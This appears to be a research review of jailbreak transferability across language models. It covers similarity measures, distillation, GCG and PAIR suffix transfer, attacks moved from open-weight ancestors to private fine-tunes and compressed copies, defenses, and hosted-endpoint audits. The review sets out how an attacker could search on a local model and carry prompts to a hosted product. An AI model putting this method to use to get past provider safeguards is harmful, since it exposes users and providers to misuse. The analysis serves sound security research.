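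The method works for models of different sizes and designs because it compares only the lists, not the activations. But it needs access to both models' internals, so an outsider can't use it on a hosted model. Angell and colleagues chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the measure look slightly better than it would on new models.

### What the comparison found

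For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues asked how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted whether it would work on the target. They counted a prompt as working if the best of the target's ten replies scored at least 0.5. This standard is lenient because a prompt with a 10% chance of success per reply would pass about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10).

They summarized the answer with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target had a higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source is no help in telling successes from failures, and 1 means that it ranks every success above every failure. They calculated the AUROC in both directions and took the average.

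In this sample, no highly similar pair of models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Angell called the overall correlation loose. The relationship was closer to a straight line among the six models with at least 14 billion parameters, but they form only 15 different pairs. The paper's total of 380 pairs counts each pair once in each direction, so only 190 are different.

Model family could explain some of it. Of the 190 pairs, 57 come from the same family, and Angell said in the talk that pairs from different families tended to be less similar. Models in a family often share training data, and probably much of their safety training, so the measured similarity may partly be a proxy for both.

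The AUROC measures how well the source ranks the prompts, not the share of them that go on to work, which is the transfer rate. Kaya's tests of 16-bit models and their 4-bit copies show how much the two can differ. The table gives both figures, calculated from the published counts with the verdict on the 4-bit copy as the source score.

| Model | Of prompts that worked at 4 bits, also worked at 16 bits | AUROC |
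|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 400 test prompts | 91% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B, 200 development prompts | 64% | 0.88 |

Qwen3-4B has the higher AUROC and the lower transfer rate. Its 4-bit copy complied more readily than the original, so many local successes failed at 16 bits, but hardly any prompt worked only at 16 bits. The ranking was good even though the copy was too easy to jailbreak. (With one reply per prompt, these AUROCs aren't comparable with the 20-model study's.)

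Angell and colleagues describe similar models as "consistently more vulnerable to the same jailbreaks", which is a stronger claim than an AUROC can support. A high AUROC may also partly reflect easy distinctions between types of jailbreak. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the version of the paper accepted for a 2026 conference, reports that persona-based jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers. Two models that are both vulnerable to role-play and unable to decode ciphers would have an AUROC above 0.5 even if they had nothing else in common.

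### Making a source more like its target

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to increase similarity directly. They used distillation, training one model (the student) on answers from another (the teacher). The teacher received only harmless instructions. The training data also included some of the student's own refusals, to preserve its safety training.

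They did this with three pairs of models from different families. With Gemma-2-27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbors to 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. Distilling one Llama model into another had almost no effect. Angell and colleagues attribute this to such models already sharing training data or a common parent from which they were distilled. An attacker who has a small model from the target's family would therefore gain little similarity by distilling the target into it.

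The researchers then took the prompts that were strong on each student and averaged their success scores on the teacher. This average, which is close to a conditional transfer rate, rose after distillation for all three pairs, both for the ready-made prompts and for GCG suffixes optimized on the student. Angell called the improvement on the ready-made prompts a little marginal, but described a relative gain for the suffixes of almost 50% in one of the larger pairs and more in another.

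The two results mean different things. The teacher and the ready-made prompts stayed the same throughout, so distillation can't have made any of those prompts work better on the teacher. It only changed which prompts counted as strong on the student. Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the student and 40 of them work on the teacher. If distillation makes the student resist 50 of the other 60, the transfer rate rises from 40% to 80%. The attacker wastes fewer attempts, but the same 40 prompts work on the teacher as before.

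One well-known role-play jailbreak was very strong on Qwen2.5-7B, at almost 0.9, and weak on Llama-3.1-8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, the Qwen model began to refuse it. When a listener asked whether this resistance came from Llama as the teacher or from the extra training, Angell replied that there wasn't enough evidence to tell.

The suffix result is better evidence of a threat, because the search on the distilled student produced new prompts. But the tests covered only three pairs, with one training run each and one type of attack. The later version of the paper concludes that similarity "causally increases" transfer. However, distillation also changes a student's style, knowledge and refusals, and any of these could affect transfer. Training a second copy of the student on a different model's answers, then attacking the same target, would show whether resemblance to that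 target is what increases transfer.

In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including Qwen's developer Alibaba, of distilling American models such as Claude and GPT, while China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and distillation a common practice (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). If the accusation is true, jailbreaks found on Qwen models might transfer better to Claude or GPT, but this is inferred from Angell and colleagues' three pairs, and no one appears to have measured it.

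### A stricter source and an easier target

Averaging the two directions of transfer hides any difference between them. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found a clear difference by direction between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models by running GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests. Suffixes from the Llama model, which they describe as more aligned, worked better on the Qwen model than Qwen suffixes did on the Llama model. Transfer from Qwen to Llama was so rare that they could find no pattern in it with their statistical analysis.

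The asymmetry may simply mean that Qwen is an easier target for suffixes from any model, since it was also the most easily jailbroken of the four by its own suffixes. It doesn't establish that a strict source model produces better jailbreaks. A suffix must be powerful to work on a strict model, but the comparison included suffixes that had failed on their own source, and GCG suffixes seldom worked on the Llama model.

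Ball and colleagues explain transfer by what a suffix does to the model's refusal direction. Subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones gives a direction in the space of activations. Earlier research found that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes refusals of harmful ones less likely. Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix moved a request back along the direction:

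push = refusal component without the suffix − refusal component with it

The push is how much a suffix lowers a request's refusal component, so a drop from 8 to 3 is a push of 5. When suffixes found on Llama were tried on Qwen, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, with the other measured factors at their averages. Transfer was less likely for requests with a higher initial refusal component. These two factors, together with movement in other directions, accounted for about 35% of the variation in success, compared with 69% when Qwen's own suffixes were tried on other requests.

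Ball and colleagues also changed the GCG search to favor a larger push. On Llama-3.2-1B, the share of request-suffix pairs that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but favoring the push too heavily reduced it to about 1%. This suggests that the push helps cause success. They tested the change only on the model they ran the search on, so the result doesn't show that a larger push improves transfer to another model.

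### Prompts fitted too closely to their source

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, ran GCG and PAIR on Llama-2-7B for 520 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to other models. Five of the targets show the range, with the figures giving the percentage of requests that succeeded:

| Target | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
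| Llama-2-13B | 1.4 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 | 67.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2 | 85.6 |
| o1-preview | 43.3 | 72.1 |

The GCG suffixes almost never worked on a larger model from the source model's family, yet they worked on Vicuna for nearly every request. Vicuna is easy to jailbreak by most methods and, according to Ball and colleagues' summary, never had the preference training that the Llama 2 chat models received. Here too, the target's weakness seems to explain more of the transfer than its relationship to the source.

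Lin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrases, which inflates the success rates. PAIR's rates look particularly doubtful because its replies averaged less than 2.5 on every target when a language model rated their harmfulness from 1 to 5. The success rate of Lin and colleagues' own method on GPT-4 fell from 97.7% to 63.6% when GPT-4 also had to judge the reply harmful.

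One study attributes failed transfer to overfitting. To measure how much each part of a prompt mattered, the researchers removed one word or token at a time and recorded how much the model's reading of the prompt's intent changed. On the source model, the GCG suffix for one request accounted for 63% of the total effect and outweighed the harmful words. On Llama-2-13B, the suffix's share fell to 35%, and the harmful words regained some of their influence. The share for the text that PAIR added fell from 67% to 43%.

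In one example request, swapping the two halves of the suffix reduced its share from 63% to 40% even on the source model. The suffix evidently depended on the exact order of its tokens, and a different model might not respond to that order in the same way. The full set agrees with this example: a related measure changed about 40% more between source and target for GCG prompts than for PAIR prompts.

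However, the 1.4% may not be entirely a failure of transfer. In Lin and colleagues' cost comparison, GCG used an average of 495 of its 500 allowed steps, so it probably seldom found a working suffix early. If many suffixes never worked on Llama-2-7B, there was little to transfer to its sibling model.

### Four explanations of transfer

Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text in general, and that similar models have the same flaws. Ball and colleagues point to a narrower mechanism, the suppression of refusal. Lin and colleagues mainly explain why transfer fails. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a fourth explanation, based on the difference between attacks on a model's input and attacks on its internal activations. All language models take text as input, so an attack made of words can be used on any of them. An attack that alters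 activations directly depends on how one model represents information internally, and should transfer only to models with similar representations.

The paper tested this by building attacks on the activations of language models, which jailbroke the models they were designed for but failed to transfer. The same reasoning could explain why researchers struggled to find transferable images, since each model converts pictures into activations through its own learned component. But sharing an input isn't sufficient for transfer, since GCG suffixes don't work on every model.

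The explanations may apply to different kinds of jailbreak. Angell said that suffixes transferred less well than the original GCG paper had reported, while persona-based prompts transferred best. Suffixes seem to work by suppressing the refusal direction, whereas a role-play sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be harmless. Angell suggested that researchers may have failed to find the cause of jailbreaks because there are several. But *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery) found that a direction extracted from one type of jailbreak could be used to weaken quite different types, which suggests at least some common mechanism.

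A listener at Angell's talk raised the most serious objection to the idea that similarity causes transfer. A Llama model just before refusal training and the same model just after would have nearly identical activations on harmless prompts but behave very differently on harmful ones. Angell accepted that someone could construct such a counterexample, but defended harmless prompts as the harder test because it is more surprising if similarity on unrelated text still predicts transfer. That reply is fair for the 20 models in the study, which had all been trained to refuse, but it doesn't help when two models differ mainly in how much they refuse.

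Angell and colleagues treat a jailbreak's strength on the source model as a good sign for transfer, but in *JailBound* the prompts that did best on the source did worse on all 45 other models. One possible reason is that Angell and colleagues' ready-made prompts were not fitted to any of the source models tested. Such a prompt can be strong only if it exploits something the model already responds to, which other models may share. A search can also make a prompt strong by exploiting peculiarities of the source, and ten good replies in a row would not show whether a prompt's strength comes from those peculiarities.

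### What similarity predicts for a compressed copy

The 20 models include no quantized copies, so applying the results to compression is an extrapolation. A good 8-bit or 4-bit copy has slightly altered versions of the original's weights, so it should give most harmless instructions the same neighbors. Its similarity to the original should be well above 0.5, which separate models rarely reach. A jailbreak's strength on the copy should then be a good guide to whether it works on the original, as the boundary explanation also predicts. In a related result, Tan and colleagues found that a released model's activations helped predict which jailbreaks would transfer to its fine-tuned versions.

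Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B refused harmful requests 62 percentage points less often than the original, while its ordinary answers seemed just as good. The similarity measure uses only harmless instructions, so it could remain high for such a copy. Measuring the refusal direction might not help either, since it was among the internal measurements that largely failed in Kadadekar's tests.

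A copy can have a high AUROC even when most of the jailbreaks that work on it fail on the original. Suppose the copy complies with 60 of 100 prompts, and the original complies only with the 20 that are strongest on the copy. The copy's ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1, but only a third of the local successes transfer. A tester with such a copy should still try the strongest prompts first, but can't use the number of local successes to estimate how many will work on the original.

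Under Lin and colleagues' explanation, optimized prompts should suffer an extra loss because rounding changes the weights the search fitted them to. That matches the drop of about 20 points when optimized prompts moved between Vicuna 13B and its AWQ copy. The explanation fits less well with PAIR's readable prompts, which lost nearly as much in that move as GCG's suffixes did, even though PAIR was much more consistent across Lin and colleagues' targets.

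Lin and colleagues searched for jailbreaks on an 8-bit copy of Llama-2-7B for their cost comparison, but they don't compare the resulting prompts with those found on the 16-bit version. Researchers could fill this gap with little change to the 20-model design. They could add several compressed copies of each model, send them the same harmless instructions and jailbreaks, and report the transfer rate in each direction alongside the AUROC. This would also show whether differences in similarity still predict transfer when similarity is above 0.5, where the existing data has very few pairs.

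## From a released model to its private fine-tunes

Some hosted models are private fine-tunes of open-weight ones. For example, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 without saying which model it had started from. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi, and Cursor then confirmed that the base model was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

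An attacker can't download a company's private fine-tune but can download the released model it was trained from. The attacker can often identify that model easily. Tan and colleagues note that some companies advertise it, and that researchers have identified the original model from a fine-tune's replies alone with over 90% accuracy. The attacker can then search for jailbreaks on the released model and try only the finished prompts on the company's product. In *One Leak Away*, they measured how many of those prompts still work after the company's fine-tuning.

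### Eight released models and forty fine-tunes

Tan and colleagues call the eight ancestors "pretrained" models, which usually means models that have only learned to predict text, but these are chat models that their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The experiment therefore tests whether a fine-tune inherits the weaknesses that remain after safety training.

Three of the models come from Meta (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B), one from Google (Gemma-7B), and four from Chinese developers (Qwen-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Baichuan2-7B). The researchers made five fine-tunes of each, using two datasets of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. The training was light, with a single pass through each dataset at a low learning rate. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this took about 45 minutes on eight data-center processors.

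The imagined attacker has the ancestor's weights and can make other fine-tunes from them, but never queries the target during the search. Using 100 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, the researchers searched for jailbreak prompts on each ancestor and then sent the prompts to the fine-tunes. They report the joint success rate for the fine-tunes.

Without a jailbreak, the ancestors and the fine-tunes answered almost none of the requests. The successes in this experiment are therefore due to the jailbreaks, which wasn't clear for the hosted models in *JailBound*. A language model judged the replies, and two people read 50 that it had counted as successes on one Llama-2-7B fine-tune. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37 and vague or incomplete content in the other 13, so a stricter judge might lower the success rates by about a quarter.

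### What the fine-tunes inherited

GCG suffixes worked better against a fine-tune when they were found on the released model it was tuned from than when they were found on the other released models. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded, averaged over the five fine-tunes of each model. The last column shows Tan and colleagues' guided method, which uses signals inside the public model that predict transfer.

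| Released model | GCG, on the released model | GCG, moved to the fine-tunes | GCG, run on the fine-tunes | Guided method, moved to the fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45 | 24.4 | 47.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24 | 9.4 | 29.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34 | 12.4 | 34.8 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43 | 17.2 | 43.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 48 | 17.8 | 48.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 86.2 |
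| Gemma-7B | 64 | 24.4 | 65.0 | 67.2 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 72 | 39.6 | 70.2 | 85.6 |

GCG did about as well when run directly on the fine-tunes (50% on average) as on the released models (48%). Fine-tuning hadn't made the models noticeably harder to jailbreak, so the lower rates for the transferred suffixes come from the transfer. On Vicuna 13B, by contrast, about half of GCG's drop came from the 4-bit copy being harder to jailbreak.

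Dividing each joint rate by GCG's success rate on the released model gives a conditional transfer rate of 36–56%, assuming both figures describe the same suffixes. The equivalent range for the two 4-bit copies of Vicuna was 38–52%. Less than an hour of further training seems to have disrupted GCG suffixes about as much as 4-bit rounding did, although the two experiments used different models and judges. AutoDAN's jailbreaks transferred more often, with a conditional rate of 58–79% on the four models it jailbroke most often.

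The guided method beat GCG even when GCG could search directly on the fine-tunes, partly because GCG is a weak attack on these models. The guided method jailbroke 82–100% of requests on the released models, and about 67–89% of those jailbreaks also worked on the fine-tunes. AutoDAN beat the guided method on four of the eight families when AutoDAN could search directly on the fine-tunes.

Tan and colleagues also tried an ensemble version of GCG, which searches on several models at once and which they classify as a method that doesn't use the ancestor. It reached 40.2% on the Llama-2-7B fine-tunes, well above ordinary GCG. But its two source models were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B itself, so the attacker did have the ancestor for this family. On fine-tunes of Llama-2-13B, which has the same developer and generation, the ensemble reached only 0.6%, so sharing weights evidently mattered much more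 than sharing a developer.

Having the right ancestor mattered less for the guided method. In a test on one fine-tune of each model, many unrelated pairs of source and target still had joint rates above 60%. Prompts from Qwen-7B worked better on the DeepSeek fine-tune than on Qwen-7B's own. DeepSeek may have been an easier target, since AutoDAN jailbroke its fine-tunes on every request when run on them directly. The choice of source also made a large difference. Prompts from Llama-2-13B averaged only about 37% on unrelated targets.

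Having the released model can help an attacker more than being able to query its private fine-tune. GCG suffixes prepared on the released Llama-2-7B succeeded on 24.4% of requests to its fine-tunes, while PAIR and TAP, which queried the fine-tunes directly, succeeded on 0% and 3–5%. This may not hold for other model families, since PAIR also did poorly on the released Llama-2-7B, where it succeeded on only 4% of requests, compared with 41% on Baichuan2-7B.

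### Predicting which prompts will carry over

An attacker who can't test prompts on the product would want to predict which ones will work there. Tan and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to make this prediction from the released model alone. They trained it on results from four fine-tunes and tested it on the fifth. For Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was about 75% or higher from roughly the fifteenth layer onward. If the researchers balanced successes and failures in the test data, as they did for a related probe, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

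The probe worked about as well when the fifth fine-tune was trained on mathematics and the other four were not. Whether a prompt survives fine-tuning therefore seems to depend partly on how the ancestor processes it, regardless of what the company trains the model to do. But the probe predicted whether a prompt would succeed on both the ancestor and the fine-tune. If the data included prompts that had failed on the ancestor, some of the probe's accuracy may come from recognizing those failures, which an attacker could find just by running the prompts.

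### Other kinds of fine-tune, and compressed ones

Tan and colleagues then tested the guided method on fine-tunes made in other ways, using one of the general-instruction datasets throughout. LoRA leaves the ancestor's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, equal in number to about 0.06% of Llama-2-7B's weights. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to write replies that score highly with a second model trained on human preferences. The researchers applied RLHF after ordinary fine-tuning, and they also compressed the ordinary fine-tunes to 8 bits (INT8) and 4 bits (NF4). The table gives the joint success rate in percent.

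| Released model | LoRA | RLHF | Ordinary, 16-bit | Ordinary, INT8 | Ordinary, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72 | 62 | 69 | 66 | 70 |
| Llama-2-13B | 66 | 54 | 62 | 62 | 57 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79 | 71 | 77 | 83 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 85 | 70 | 83 | 86 | 79 |
| Qwen-7B | 77 | 68 | 76 | 76 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 76 | 81 | 85 | 80 |
| Gemma-7B | 71 | 60 | 71 | 72 | 69 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 84 | 74 | 82 | 80 | 82 |
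| **Average** | **77.0** | **66.9** | **75.1** | **76.3** | **73.5** |

RLHF reduced transfer for every family, by 5 to 13 points. LoRA made little difference, although it changes far fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers found the prompts on the 16-bit released model, so the INT8 and NF4 targets differ from the source in both training and precision. Comparing their columns with the 16-bit column isolates the effect of compression. Compression changed the average rate by less than two points in either direction, and no single rate by more than six. With 100 requests per model, chance could explain all these differences.

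The loss of about 20 points on Vicuna 13B may be due to the attacks used there. PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG fitted their prompts to a single version of Vicuna, whereas the guided method favors prompts that should survive changes to the weights, including rounding. Running ordinary GCG against the compressed fine-tunes would have tested this, but Tan and colleagues didn't do so. They also didn't compress the source model, which an attacker with a desktop computer would do.

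A follow-up by an overlapping team found the same stability in merged models. Developers can combine several fine-tunes of one ancestor without further training by adding up their changes to its weights:

merged weights = ancestor's weights + sum of (coefficient × change made by each fine-tune)

Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, searched for suffixes that would work across many such merges, then tested them on merges of fine-tunes they hadn't used in the search. Success rates ranged from 61.3% to 89.1% across six families, compared with 11.0–23.5% for GCG suffixes found on the ancestor. The two papers use the same name for their measures, but these rates count every success on the target. Transfer to merges with a different ancestor was much weaker.

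Zhe and colleagues also compressed merged models made with six methods. The success rates were 58.2–67.5% at 16 bits, 56.6–66.5% in INT8 and 58.6–68.9% in NF4. Compression changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points for any one merging method. These suffixes also came from a search for prompts that work on many versions of the weights.

### Targets with extra safety training

None of the five datasets in the main experiment was meant to make a model safer. A company might add its own safety training, and Tan and colleagues tested three such methods against the guided method. One added 1,000 harmful requests with refusals to the training data. Another added 1,000 examples labeled with the intent behind the request. The third, circuit breakers, alters a model's activations to disrupt harmful replies. They also tested their own defense, PGP-Guard, which rearranges the ancestor's weights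 before fine-tuning.

| Protection | Average joint success rate | Range over eight families |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 62.6–89.0% |
| Examples of refusals | 64.9% | 51.6–75.4% |
| Examples labeled by intent | 59.7% | 47.4–72.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 58.6% | 48.0–66.8% |
| PGP-Guard | 26.1% | 16.4–33.8% |

Training on the refusal examples lowered the rate by 20 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only 3 for Llama-2-7B. Zhe and colleagues found that the same kind of training lowered jailbreak success by only 2 to 6 points in merged models from three families.

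Safety training can stop less adaptable attacks completely. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested altered images on two sizes of Qwen2-VL. Images from an ordinary gradient search jailbroke the released models on 80–99% of requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 3,927 safety examples. When this training updated the part of the model that first processes images, their success rate fell to zero. When it left that part unchanged, the images still worked on 24–71% of requests.

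The researchers' own search, which allows for changes in the weights, produced images that worked much better. After safety training of the whole model, these images still succeeded on 96.4% of requests to the smaller model and 86.5% to the larger one. The judge was lenient, since it checked for an agreeing phrase and the absence of refusal phrases, and the accompanying text had told the model to begin with that agreeing phrase. But the text alone worked on no more than 9% of requests after safety training, so most of the successes depended on the images. The images transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation from the same developer, which again suggests that the weakness is passed on through the weights.

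This result only partly carries over to text. When Tan and colleagues adapted the image method to GCG suffixes, it averaged 25% across their fine-tunes, compared with 22% for ordinary GCG.

In other text experiments, some safety training blocked ordinary suffixes. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes optimized on released models in three families became ineffective after LoRA training designed as a defense. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), standard GCG suffixes from a related model never worked on a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tune trained to resist hidden instructions. Tan and colleagues' high rates for LoRA targets therefore apply to ordinary training, and the purpose of the training may matter more than how many weights it changes.

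*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) trained five models so that their activations on harmful requests no longer resembled those of another model. GCG suffixes from 20 source models then succeeded at most 1.1% of the time, down from 36% on the most vulnerable model, Mistral-7B. The training takes 15 to 30 minutes on one GPU and uses only 30 harmful requests. It made the models refuse up to 7.7 percentage points more often on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. It also did little against TAP, which jailbroke Llama-3-8B on 42% of requests when it could query the defended model, down from 50% before the training. Most of the 20 sources were unrelated to any given target, so the GCG result doesn't show whether the defense would stop a guided search on the target's own ancestor.

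Companies can also weaken refusals without meaning to. When Wang and colleagues trained the language part of Qwen2-VL-7B on about 205,000 general examples, the share of plain harmful requests it didn't refuse rose from 0.4% to 45.4%. The effect was smaller in *SafeGene* (2026), where ordinary task training raised average attack success from 32.2% to 39.9% across five model families. Weaker refusals can raise a fine-tune's transfer rate even if it inherited no particular weakness. Tan and colleagues' fine-tunes kept refusing nearly all plain requests, perhaps because their training was light.

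A company checking its safety training should also search for jailbreaks on the fine-tune itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests GCG with suffixes found on the unmodified model, although three other attacks search directly on each fine-tune. In Tan and colleagues' data, GCG suffixes transferred from the model a fine-tune was built on succeeded less than half as often as suffixes found on the fine-tune. A low success rate with transferred suffixes therefore needn't mean that a model is hard to jailbreak.

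### A defense that rearranges the weights

With PGP-Guard, the company alters the released model before fine-tuning it and keeps the details of the changes private. It reorders units inside the network, then multiplies some weights by random factors and adjusts matching weights to cancel the effect. The altered model gives the same outputs as the original, but its weights and internal activations are different.

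The defense may work by causing the same fine-tuning to change the model more. Before fine-tuning, the altered model gives the same output as the original for every prompt, so it has all the same jailbreaks. Reordering the units shouldn't affect training, since each unit would receive the same updates in its new position, but rescaling can make a training step of a given size have a larger or smaller effect on the model's behavior. However, transfer stayed about the same when Tan and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for an undefended Llama-2-7B fine-tune, which counts against this explanation.

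PGP-Guard slightly reduced Llama-2-7B's measured performance on programming but not on mathematics. Accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3% with the defense and 28.3% without it, a difference Tan and colleagues attribute to normal variation. The share of programming replies with valid syntax fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one coding dataset and from 100% to 96.1% on the other. They consider these losses minor. Valid syntax is a low standard, though, because a program can have it and still not work.

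An attacker who knows about the defense could guess a rearrangement, apply it to the public model and fine-tune a stand-in. The researchers tried this ten times for each of three families. The best guess for each fine-tune gave a success rate of 22–38%, not far above the rates without guessing. Each attempt took about 12 hours of processor time.

### Heavier training and larger models

Most of the models in Tan and colleagues' main experiment date from 2023 or early 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The guided method also worked on fine-tunes of three smaller models, with joint rates of 58–85%, and of two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, at 52–64%. But the researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter models only with LoRA, and acknowledge that full fine-tuning at that size might give a different result. The experiments also didn't include a provider's filters.

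A commercial fine-tune may have had far more training than any of these targets. eWeek reports that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this training changed the model's benchmark results. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Many jailbreaks that work on a released model may fail on a fine-tune trained this heavily. The drop after RLHF suggests this, but experiments with less than an hour of training can't show how quickly jailbreaks stop transferring as training continues.

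An attacker with a desktop computer would usually work on a compressed copy of the released model. A jailbreak found there has to survive both the return to 16 bits and the company's fine-tuning. If each change independently preserved 45% of working GCG suffixes, about 20% would survive both (0.45 × 0.45). The real figure is probably higher, because a suffix that survives one change to the weights is more likely to survive another.

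## What a hosted service adds to the model

A hosted model can be open-weight or closed. A provider runs an open-weight model for its customers, but an attacker can download the same weights. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, keeps the weights private and runs the model behind further safeguards. In either case, a jailbreak found on a local model has to work under the provider's number format and settings. On a closed model, it may also have to pass filters that were absent from the local search.

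### Hosted open-weight models seldom run at 16 bits

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the precision that providers advertise for 37 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many competing providers. An endpoint is one provider's version of one model. FP8 and FP4 are 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

| Advertised precision | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B-it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
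| 16-bit (BF16 or FP16) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 4-bit (FP4) | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Not stated | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Of the 27 endpoints with a stated precision, 23 run below 16 bits. Small and large providers count equally in this figure, which is based on the precision they advertise. That precision describes only the weights, and a provider can compress the cache as well. In one of the tests described earlier, compressing the cache alone turned 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals into compliance.

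Some models have no 16-bit original for a jailbreak to transfer to. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI did the later stages of training these two open-weight models, including teaching them to refuse, with over 90% of the weights in MXFP4, a format that takes 4.25 bits per weight. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so people can run the original at home, and a provider that serves the same file adds no rounding. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in FP8 and released the weights in that format, so an 8-bit endpoint for V3 can also serve the original.

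Du and colleagues point out that two 16-bit servers may run the same model in different number formats, one in BF16 and the other in FP16, depending on software defaults.

"Full-precision hosted model" therefore poorly describes how providers ran these open-weight models in 2026. A jailbreak found on a 4-bit local file is more likely to face an 8-bit hosted model than a 16-bit one. The difference probably has little effect on how often ready-made prompts transfer, since 8-bit copies complied about as often as their originals in Kaya's tests. Where a provider advertises its format, an attacker can also search for jailbreaks on a copy in the same format.

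### What audits of endpoints can detect

Outsiders can check an endpoint by comparing its replies with those of the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for 31 endpoints from nine providers, covering four of Meta's Llama models. In the main test they sent 25 prompts, collected an average of ten replies to each from the endpoint and from the reference weights, and counted how many characters matched, position by position, between pairs of replies to the same prompt. The test statistic is

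distance = agreement within the endpoint's replies + agreement within the reference replies − 2 × agreement between the two sets

If the endpoint runs the reference model, its replies should match the reference replies about as well as replies within each set match each other, so the distance between the sets should be close to zero. Gao and colleagues accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as a valid reference, but 11 of the 31 endpoints still failed, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

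A failure doesn't prove that a provider quantized the model, because a watermark or a wrongly implemented sampling setting would also change the replies. Nor does a pass prove that the model runs at 16 bits. Only two providers had disclosed changes that alter outputs. One of them, Together AI, had disclosed quantization, yet all its endpoints passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which had no part in the study.)

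More recent audits try to catch providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. Mei and colleagues score each reply by how unlikely the advertised model would be to produce it, adjust for the endpoint's overall randomness, and count the replies that still look unlikely. On Qwen3.8-27B, the three FP4 endpoints almost never triggered an alarm. An 8-bit endpoint that adds its own system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message) triggered one in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. *AgentProv* (2026) also reports that system prompts cause text-based audits to flag honest providers. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), whether an audit can detect 4-bit serving depends on the model and the test questions.

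A provider's instructions can change the text of ordinary replies more than 4-bit compression does. This may not be true of refusals, which neither of the two audits with published endpoint results measured. Kadadekar's compressed copies of Llama-3.2-1B lost most of their refusals while their ordinary answers seemed as good as before. An audit based on everyday prompts could miss that kind of change.

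### Settings that matter when the weights are identical

A system prompt can make transfer fail or succeed. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. If a provider's system message forbids a topic, a jailbreak in the user's message has to overcome an instruction that the local test didn't include. If instead the local program sends a cautious system prompt by default and the hosted endpoint sends none, a jailbreak that failed locally might work on the hosted model.

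The local program and the hosted service can also use different chat templates, which wrap each message in markers showing who is speaking and where the message ends. gpt-oss has its own template, called harmony, and OpenAI describes using it properly as critical to getting the best out of the models. A GCG search scores a suffix with the template's markers around it, so if the local program uses the wrong template, the search fits the suffix to input that the hosted model will never receive. A jailbreak in ordinary prose should depend less on the markers.

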